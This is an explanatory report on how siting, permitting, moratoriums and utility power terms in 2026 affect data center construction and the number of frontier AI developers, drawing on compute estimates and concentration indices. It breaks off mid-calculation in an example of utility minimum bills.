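# Siting, power and permitting costs and the number of frontier AI developers

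## What training a frontier model takes and who can do it now

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the organizations that train them are frontier developers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips. These are housed in data centers, large buildings with heavy electrical, cooling and networking equipment. The biggest data centers draw as much power as several hundred thousand homes. A data center needs suitably zoned land, permits and a connection to the electric grid, and a local government or utility can delay or refuse any of these, or make it more expensive.

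Infrastructure friction is the delay, cost and risk of refusal that siting, permitting and power supply add to building a data center. If only large companies can bear it, it could reduce the number of organizations able to train frontier models. That would matter for AI safety, though people disagree about whether having a few large developers is less dangerous than having many.

### Chips, data centers and gigawatts

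A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. A training run finds good values for these parameters. Each chip computes the model's predictions for part of a batch of text, compares them with the words that follow, and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The chips then pool their results, update the parameters and start on the next batch. One round takes seconds, and a long run repeats it for weeks or months. The chips need very fast links because they exchange results in every round, and these links are easiest to provide when the chips are close together.

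The data center supplies electricity, cooling, network connections and storage. The developer rarely buys the building. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI contract for reserved chip capacity, bandwidth and storage. Firms that own chips but no building can rent space for them from a colocation provider.

Builders, utilities and AI companies all describe AI data centers by their power draw, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs at the time, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), puts the draw of each H100 at about 1,450 watts, including the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. At that rate, the chips drew about 23 megawatts. Cooling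 and electrical losses multiply a site's draw by 1.1 to 1.7, so the run needed about 26 to 40 megawatts. The 100,000-chip cluster Meta built later that year would draw 145 megawatts before cooling and electrical losses. By March 2026 SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity, nearly all of it at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

Chips differ, so Epoch AI also converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and draws about 2,090 watts, or a little over 800 watts per H100-equivalent. Because of such efficiency gains, OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its power capacity grew between nine and ten times, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. The 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million average American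 homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). AI computing worldwide draws more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

The final training run is only a small part of what a frontier developer needs. Researchers first test many ideas at smaller scale, and Epoch AI estimates that these experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI used some 900,000 H100-equivalents, about half its fleet, for research and training and the rest to serve customers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.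 To match OpenAI's research effort at the end of 2025, a company would have needed more than fifty times the computing power that Meta used for the Llama 3 training run. Capacity on that scale is expensive even without siting, power or permitting problems. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data center.

### Owners, developers and sellers

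People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that a few firms own the computing power, train the best models, or sell access to models. Each claim is about a different set of companies, though the sets overlap.

The five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In the same data, Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Much of the remainder belongs to smaller owners, including neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

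Hyperscalers rent their chips to other companies and use them in their own AI labs. Google and Meta also use a great many to choose which advertisements and posts to show. Epoch AI judges the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon to be much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. So two of the largest owners of AI chips have no leading model, while OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models but own very few chips.

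Epoch AI has estimated the total computing power that each of the five best-supplied labs used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | A share of Google's own fleet |
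| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | A share of Meta's own fleet, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's Colossus sites, plus some rented capacity |

The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company published its power capacity. The estimate for Anthropic is based largely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

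The five labs' medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at the end of 2025 at about 16 million, out of roughly 20 million sold, assuming a chip takes one quarter to install. The five labs' share is then about 38%. If installation takes two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share is closer to half. Either way, a large amount of AI computing power was used for something other than training or serving the leading labs' models.

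These figures go out of date quickly because world computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The evidence for 2026 is patchier, but all of it points to further growth. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing in all of 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents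 by mid-2026, but it rented some of that capacity to Anthropic, leaving perhaps 1.1 million for its own lab. The order of the table may well have changed.

A frontier developer can rely heavily on leased computing capacity instead of building its own data centers, as Anthropic does. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the company bought only $482 million of property and equipment between January and June 2026, while it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion for capacity not yet delivered. Its reliance on leasing may decrease somewhat, since the same filing includes plans for the company's own data centers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

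One of the sites under contract is Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt project described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). TeraWulf, the site's developer, is responsible for completing the buildings. Project companies that TeraWulf sponsors borrow the money and own the buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google promises to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. A separate company owns the chips and exists only to buy them and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI writes that a site developer brings a large power connection, completed grid studies, permits, equipment and an established construction pipeline to such a deal, and that an empty parcel of land cannot replace these.

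Siting, power and permitting problems therefore affect companies like TeraWulf first. If a town refuses a permit, the developer loses the project, but Anthropic is worse off only if it cannot find equivalent capacity elsewhere at a similar price and date.

The companies that sell access to models are a larger and more varied group than those that train frontier models. Frontier developers sell access to their own models, and hyperscalers also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a company with a modest number of chips can sell access to a model it did not help train.

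### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities often summarize a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. This is less than four because squaring gives large shares more weight. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, the equivalent of between five and six equal firms.

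The economist Piyush Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. The values below are from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The first covers models released in 2025, and the rest are as of July 2026. The last column shows the result of the division just described.

| Layer | What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | Frontier models released, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
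| Model usage | Traffic on one platform, OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Cloud revenue | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | Market share | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share of TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML is the only maker | about 10,000 | 1 |

Market concentration rises steeply toward the physical inputs. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies concerns the least concentrated part of the supply chain. The point is strong for chips, because all developers already depend on one packaging company and one maker of lithography machines, regardless of how permits affect the number of developers. Akimitsu gives electricity no concentration score in the table because the constraint is the wait for a grid connection and the pace of approvals, which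 market share doesn't capture, and adds that power "is becoming the layer that decides who can build new data centers."

The low scores at the top of the table need more careful interpretation. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. On July 20, 2026, its largest provider had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%, so the score was about 1,150. Akimitsu calls this a proxy and a snapshot of one platform. The data leave out direct use of ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch between models, often to cheaper ones. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for about 66% of activity on the platform.

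Even complete usage data would not show how many developers can train a frontier model. A firm can sell a lot of access to a small, cheap model that it trained with a few thousand chips. When customers move to such models, the index falls even though no new developer has become able to train at the frontier. Conversely, a lab with enough chips for a frontier run may have few customers or may keep its best model for internal use. The cloud score has a similar weakness because cloud revenue includes ordinary web hosting and business software alongside AI.

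The score of 490 comes from a count of releases, which gives a modest model the same weight as the year's most expensive one. The sample contains 164 "frontier models" for 2025, far more than the handful that were the most capable in the world at any one time.

Developers' computing power is closer to what matters for training. Treating the five labs in Epoch AI's table as the whole market gives shares from 28% for OpenAI down to 10% for SpaceXAI. The index is then about 2,200, nearly twice the usage score. That is above the threshold for a highly concentrated market and equivalent to four or five equal firms. This figure overstates concentration because it leaves out all other developers, but it describes the group that infrastructure friction might shrink.

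### Who trains at the frontier in 2026

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists five American organizations as having the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic (Claude); Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI (Grok). All five belong on any list of current frontier developers, but they are not equally strong, and having the chips does not guarantee having the best model. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at the second Colossus site that month, according to a passage from its stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

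Epoch AI's definition also includes developers with fewer resources whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese labs. The best known include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". China's companies together own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, and the country's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But China matches or exceeds the United States in number of releases. Of Akimitsu's 164 models for 2025, 79 are Chinese and 68 are American.

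Some other organizations have not reached the frontier but might. Microsoft and Amazon have the chips and the money. Reflection AI, a startup, has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, which gives some idea of what an attempt costs a new company.

By a strict count, there are about five frontier developers, or about eight including the strongest Chinese labs. Losing even one would be a noticeable change. The Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' chips, so having less computing power does not necessarily exclude a developer from the group. A developer that lacked capacity because of siting, power or permitting problems might fall some months behind and still train powerful models.

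### From a refused permit to the number of developers

The argument that obstacles to building data centers reduce the number of frontier developers, and that this matters, requires four claims to be true. The first is that local opposition, permit rules and utilities' terms add substantial cost or delay to data centers. The second is that this burden falls harder on some developers than on others. The third is that some of the harder-hit developers give up training at the frontier rather than pay more, wait, rent from someone else or build in another country. The fourth is that having fewer developers raises or lowers the risks from AI.

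Any one of these can be false while the others are true. A cost may be real but too small to matter beside $38 billion for a gigawatt. Delay could do more harm than cost, since at recent growth rates the world's AI computing power would double during a seven-month delay. It is harder to guess from the figures so far how unequally the burden falls, because two of the strongest developers are tenants. Their landlords might spread the extra cost evenly over all customers. They might also give their available capacity to the tenants with the best credit or, if they are hyperscalers, keep it for their own labs.

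## How zoning, permits and moratoriums delay a data center

A large data center in the United States needs permission from several bodies. A city or county decides how the owner may use the land. A state environmental agency issues air and water permits. A utility or grid operator approves the power connection, and a federal commission rules on any interstate gas pipeline the site needs. The data center cannot open until the slowest of them has agreed. Getting from buying the land to delivering the building can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction through local filings and satellite images.

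### One project's path through the approvals

Project Jupiter is a campus that the developer STACK Infrastructure plans for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It is part of Stargate, the building program that supplies computing power to OpenAI. Under the public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

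Developers first need control of the land, and they often sign contracts to buy it later so that they can walk away if the approvals fail. The cost of this step rarely becomes public, but a Texas lawsuit disclosed it for Project Aquila, a 1,235-megawatt data center that RCM Hill wants to build near Hillsboro. RCM Hill said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project, and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the finished data center would cost about $47 billion. A developer that loses its site this early therefore loses more than a year, but only a small fraction of what the data center would have cost.

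Next, if the local zoning code does not allow a data center on the land, the developer asks for a rezoning or a special-use permit, which allows one under conditions on matters such as noise, height and distance from homes. Planning staff review the request, a planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board votes. This usually takes months and can take more than a year. Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025, and the county approved it in April 2026. Refusals are common at this stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues list rejected rezonings in Georgia and withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states, and say that nearly all of these projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection agreement.

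Jupiter's documented problems came later, with state and federal agencies. The developers planned to power the whole campus from two on-site gas plants, so without an air permit the campus would have no electricity. The Clean Air Act treats a gas plant of this type as a major source if it can emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. A major source needs a stricter permit, which requires modeling of the local air and the best available pollution controls, and the agency may take a year to decide. Jupiter's applicant asked for limits of 248.90 tons for one plant and 249.97 tons for the other, which would have kept both just under the threshold. The dates below are from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

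| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Applicant | Applied to the New Mexico Environment Department for two air permits |
| December 2025 | Environment Department | Called the applications incomplete, calculating that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons |
| January 22, 2026 | Environment Department | Accepted the applications as complete, with decisions due April 22 |
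| January 29 | Transwestern, a pipeline company | Asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast approval of a gas pipeline to the site |
| March 20 | State Land Office | Refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land |
| March 23 | Environment Department | Ordered a public hearing and moved its decisions to July 21 |
| April 13 | FERC staff | Protested that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the pipeline |
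| April 27 | Oracle | Withdrew the gas turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead |
| May 15 | FERC | Opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land |

The hearing doubled the state's review from 90 days to 180. The department had received about 7,155 public comments, and the applicant had said it was about to change its plans. Fuel cells solved the air pollution problem, since Oracle expects them to emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. But fuel cells also need gas, and Transwestern has told FERC under oath that no workable pipeline route avoids the state land. In June Oracle still told investors that its customer would get capacity in the first half of 2027. If Knuhtsen and colleagues are right about 2029, the wait for a pipeline will delay the campus by about two years.

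Water permits work similarly. The state agency decides what the site may discharge, and the developer also needs a supply contract with a local utility or its own water right.

Lawsuits and formal challenges can come at any stage and from either side. Opponents usually challenge permits. In Texas they asked the state environmental agency for hearings on three air permits for Fermi's Project Matador, a data center and power plant campus near Amarillo. The agency refused every request, according to *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*, a statement by Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of the project. Developers also sue. In May 2026 commissioners in Hill County, where Project Aquila would stand, voted 3 to 2 to pause new data centers, power plants and large batteries outside the county's towns. The developer RCM Hill argued in federal court that the county had no power to do this and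 sought more than $100 million in damages, according to Beck's *Texas County Walks Back Data Center Ban After $100M Suit* (2026). By early June the county had replaced the pause with new review requirements.

### The pauses of 2026

Hill County's pause was a moratorium, a temporary government halt on approving new data centers. Unlike a refusal, it stops all projects of a certain kind in an area, however good the application.

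New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on data centers. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts new data centers needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause can last until July 2027. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hughes writes in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026) that the governor decided to act alone. The order halted an estimated $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). On December 2 a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New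 York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

Maine had nearly acted first. In April its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override the veto. The pause would have had little effect on the national buildout, because Knuhtsen and colleagues put the capacity planned in all of Maine at under 5 megawatts. With a total that low, they evidently consider the Jay project too uncertain to count.

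Oregon had already stopped data center projects on state land. On October 9 it extended the halt to air and water-discharge permits, through July 1, 2027 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, SemiAnalysis). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. No federal moratorium is in force, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote in May that few people expected the bill to advance in either chamber.

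Texas matters far more to the industry than these other states. It has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility commission and ERCOT, its grid operator, to stop approving data centers until they had audited the projects in the queue for a grid connection. The queue then held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 gigawatts of requested power, over five times the grid's record demand, The Texas Tribune reported. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). Regulators are asking who owns each project, what tax breaks it will use, how much water it will need, and how much of its power will come from the grid.

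Developers could still have avoided the grid by generating their own power, and many planned to. Nearly half of the gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would serve data centers directly, according to a post by the American College of Environmental Lawyers, and environmental permits are the main form of regulation for such sites. On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing those permits to data center projects as well.

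Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a longer moratorium. Two weeks later, the commission resumed issuing environmental permits, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). The environmental freeze had lasted eight weeks. The pause on grid approvals will probably continue at least until ERCOT files its audit, which it hopes to do on December 10.

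Both could return in January, when Hinojosa takes office. She has promised to block any new permits until the legislature gives communities a say and protects household bills and water supplies. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Barkin and colleagues expect new rules to take effect in late summer. A freeze from her inauguration until then would last about seven months.

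Counts of local measures vary widely. Davis Wright Tremaine cited a tally of more than 54 local moratoriums in May. The newsletter Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* tracked 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by August. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* includes permanent bans. All of these counts are large or rising fast. Voters added more measures on November 3, when most of 41 local and state votes in ten states favored restrictions or bans.

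Many places that passed moratoriums had no data center to stop. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium without having received any proposals, and Independence County, Arkansas, paused data centers through 2031 with no specific project in mind, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The number of moratoriums is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power they delay.

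### Two measurements of the delay

Data Center Watch tracks opposition to data centers across the country and reports each quarter on blocked or delayed projects. Its report on the second quarter of 2026 led to newspaper headlines about $68 billion of disrupted projects. SemiAnalysis published a much smaller estimate in October. It found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with a moratorium but expected only about 2.3 gigawatts of it, in three projects, to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. It also expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

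The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Data Center Watch measures in dollars and SemiAnalysis in gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, $68 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. However, the announced cost of a project often excludes chips. If most of the $68 billion was for land, buildings and power equipment, the projects' capacity would be several times larger.

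The bigger difference is which projects each one counts. Data Center Watch starts with disputes, so a proposal can enter its total before the developer has ordered any equipment. SemiAnalysis starts with projects it already expects to be built and leaves out most early proposals, which account for a lot of capacity. In April, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large power users, and Knuhtsen and colleagues considered 311 gigawatts of those requests to be "phantom" data center demand.

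SemiAnalysis then checks each remaining project against the local rules. A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site, blocks a permit the developer still needs, and lasts past the date the developer needs that permit. Most projects in moratorium areas do not meet all three conditions. Some already have legal protection, and others will not need the blocked permit until after the moratorium ends.

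This method is more informative about the supply of computing power than a total of disputed investment. If a town blocks a proposal and the developer builds in the next county instead, the project's full value still counts toward that total, although little capacity is lost. A national total of $68 billion also does not measure how much investment went ahead without trouble.

The SemiAnalysis figure also has gaps, most of which make the problem look smaller. It excludes the Texas environmental freeze. It covers only moratoriums, so it would miss Project Jupiter, which is stuck because of a pipeline. It also leaves out developers that give up on a hostile town before filing anything, and the price of the concessions that others make to win a vote. The estimate has risen since September, when SemiAnalysis put the delayed capacity at 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20.

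The public can't check either organization's work project by project, because Data Center Watch sells its full reports and SemiAnalysis sells its database to investors and technology companies. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that their forecast of hyperscalers' own construction for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months to June. That stability doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is accurate.

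The low figure is most convincing for 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 40 campuses with more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction, most of them over half finished. A moratorium on new permits would come too late to stop these. The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. Barkin and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts that year, but construction has not started on most of it. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the total, or about 18 gigawatts. In an article published just before the election, they called a long freeze on Texas environmental permits the biggest risk to their forecast.

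### Who loses when permits stop

The size thresholds are based on a site's power draw, not the company's size. A new site built just for Meta's Llama 3 training run, at 26 to 40 megawatts, would have exceeded Maine's proposed limit but not New York's. A new frontier site today would draw hundreds of megawatts, so on paper both rules would apply equally to Google and a startup.

The effect is less equal in practice, because most of the measures apply only to new projects. New York's order halts new sites, and the federal bill would halt new construction. The Texas grid pause does not affect data centers that are already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, and the environmental freeze stopped the commission from issuing new permits but did not cancel those already issued. Lake Mariner, the 378-megawatt site under contract to Anthropic,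 is in western New York. A competitor that proposed an identical site there today would have to wait for New York's pause to end.

A company that built early can also keep adding computing capacity at its permitted sites for a while without new approvals, by installing more efficient chips. Air permits limit emissions and grid agreements limit megawatts, but neither limits how much computing a company does with the power. By Epoch AI's figures, replacing H100 chips with GB200s yields about 1.7 times as much computing from the same electricity.

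This advantage shrinks quickly at the current pace of growth. If OpenAI's power capacity keeps growing about threefold a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, its current sites will cover only about a third of its needs a year from now. The rest will have to come from new sites or expansions, which face the same rules as everyone else's. So a pause of a few months favors companies that already have sites. A pause of several years would hold those companies back too, though they would still have their existing sites and a newcomer would have none.

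Large companies also gain from having many sites in development. Suppose that every site in a moratorium area has an 11% chance of a serious delay, which is the share of capacity in the October estimate, and that the delays are independent of each other. A company with a single site then has an 11% chance that all its new capacity will be late. A company with ten equal sites has a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of a delay at one or more of them, but only about a 1 in 400 chance that half or more will be late. On average, both companies would have 11% of their new capacity delayed, but the smaller one risks having all of it delayed at once, and could then lose a customer, a loan or a whole generation of models.

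In practice, delays at different sites are correlated. A statewide pause holds up all of a company's unpermitted sites in that state, so having ten sites waiting for permits in Texas would not have protected a company in September. The company needs sites in several states, under different regulators. Cost alone does not prevent a smaller firm from doing this. If Project Aquila is typical, the early work on ten candidate sites costs about $10 million, plus whatever the land contracts commit the company to. The deposits utilities require for grid connections add much more. Pursuing ten applications at once also takes staff and time, and the hyperscalers started years ago.

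A developer's experience also affects how long a data center is delayed. Nebius, a neocloud, hired a developer that had never built a data center in the United States for its New Jersey campus. The developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December. Late equipment and slow installation caused most of the delay, and no moratorium was involved. The first 50-megawatt building took 10 or 11 months instead of four, a delay of at least six months, compared with eight weeks for the Texas environmental freeze.

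Few frontier developers appear on financial analysts' lists of the companies most at risk. Bickerton reports that Morgan Stanley named MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital, SEI and Galaxy Digital as the data center developers most exposed to Texas, and that Baird, an investment bank, named Oracle and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that a moratorium could hurt. Most of the developers Morgan Stanley named moved into AI from bitcoin mining and lease space to other companies. OpenAI rents from both Oracle and CoreWeave, so a moratorium could still affect it, but a tenant can sign with several landlords in different states and leave each landlord to deal with its own county board.

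Of the five leading American developers, SpaceXAI depends most on one place, the Memphis area. By July 2026 it had looked at several Texas sites for a data center that could match or exceed its two Memphis sites combined. A long freeze under Hinojosa could delay that expansion, but SpaceX would keep the gigawatt it already has and could look for land in another state. A new company whose first large site was in Texas would have no capacity of its own until the freeze ended, and would have to rent capacity to train a frontier model in the meantime.

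## How a data center gets power and what it must pay first

A data center with zoning and permits still needs electricity, and the wait for a grid connection can be longer than construction. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, puts construction of a hyperscale data center at 12 to 18 months. In *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist write that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years to bring a new site online.

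Utilities also ask for money or a financial guarantee long before they deliver power. Their customer is usually the data center's owner, so if a frontier developer rents, its landlord covers this cost at first.

### From the request to the exit fee

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, has terms that illustrate each step. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved its large-load tariff, a set of terms for very large power users. The tariff covers data centers that add more than 25 megawatts. The details below are from a summary by the law firm Vorys, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

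The developer first requests a number of megawatts at a site, which it must own or have the exclusive right to. The request goes into the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a utility or grid operator to study and connect them. The developer then pays for a load study, at an estimated $10,000 to $100,000 depending on the project's size and complexity. Engineers model whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new demand at the busiest hours of the year, including when a major line is out of service. The utility AEP Ohio aims to finish the study within 45 days, or 60 if the regional transmission network needs upgrades.

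If the grid needs new equipment, some utilities take a nonrefundable payment up front, and others build at their own expense and recover the cost over many years through electricity rates. At AEP Ohio, the customer has 60 days after the study to sign two documents. The first is a letter of agreement, which requires the customer to reimburse all construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The second is the electric service agreement, which includes the utility's estimate of when power will be available. A customer that misses a deadline goes to the back of the queue.

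The service agreement can allow the data center up to four years to ramp up to full power, followed by at least eight more years. Throughout, the customer owes a minimum bill based on a share of its contracted power, even if it uses less. AEP Ohio raised that share from 65% to as much as 85%. A data center that contracts for 500 megawatts and uses only 300 would pay demand charges on as much as 425 megawatts.

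A customer can leave early starting five years after the ramp ends, but it must pay an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. With a four-year ramp, the earliest exit is at the end of year nine, when the shortest contract has three years left. The fee equals the minimum charges for those years, so leaving saves the customer almost nothing. The main relief is that the customer can ask AEP Ohio to try to assign up to a quarter of the customer's capacity to another customer.

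Other utilities have similar terms. Dominion Energy serves Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center market. Its new rate for very large customers takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires a contract of at least 14 years, according to *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the energy consultancy E3. The older rate required a one-year contract.

### Why utilities ask for collateral

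A utility often has to build before its new customer pays anything. Suppose it spends $100 million on a substation and lines for a data center that never opens. The equipment is of little use to anyone else, but the utility will normally ask its regulator to let it recover the cost from its remaining customers. A million customers would each pay about $100. A data center that opens at half its planned size causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

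A minimum bill protects the utility only if the customer can pay it. A developer typically sets up a separate company for each site, and if the project fails, that company may own little besides the land. Utilities therefore ask for collateral, which is cash or a bank guarantee that they can draw on if the customer stops paying.

E3's *Balancing Risk and Growth* (2025), funded by an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, argues that the collateral a utility requires should track its actual financial exposure. A developer would first pay a small fee and a study deposit, then post some collateral around the time it signs the service agreement and more before the utility spends heavily on construction. The utility would return some of the collateral after the data center had paid its bills for a while. E3 objects to blanket rules, such as requiring every project to have a letter of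 credit from an A-rated bank, because they can exclude sound projects with unusual financing. According to the report, developers that lease space often need a signed power agreement to attract a tenant, but without a tenant they may struggle to raise the collateral for that agreement. The report's sponsor would benefit from lower collateral, but this account is specific and plausible.

A hyperscaler that builds data centers for its own use doesn't have this problem. E3 has proposed a scoring system that utilities could use to set collateral, but even that system gives full marks for financial strength only to projects with an investment-grade parent or a private equity sponsor worth at least $1 billion. It is hard to avoid favoring financially strong companies to some degree, since collateral exists to protect against weak ones.

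AEP Ohio requires customers to post collateral equal to 50% of their minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. It waives this requirement for customers that have credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and hold cash of more than ten times the collateral.

### An illustration for a 500-megawatt site

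Consider a 500-megawatt data center with an 80% minimum bill and a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month. The minimum bill is

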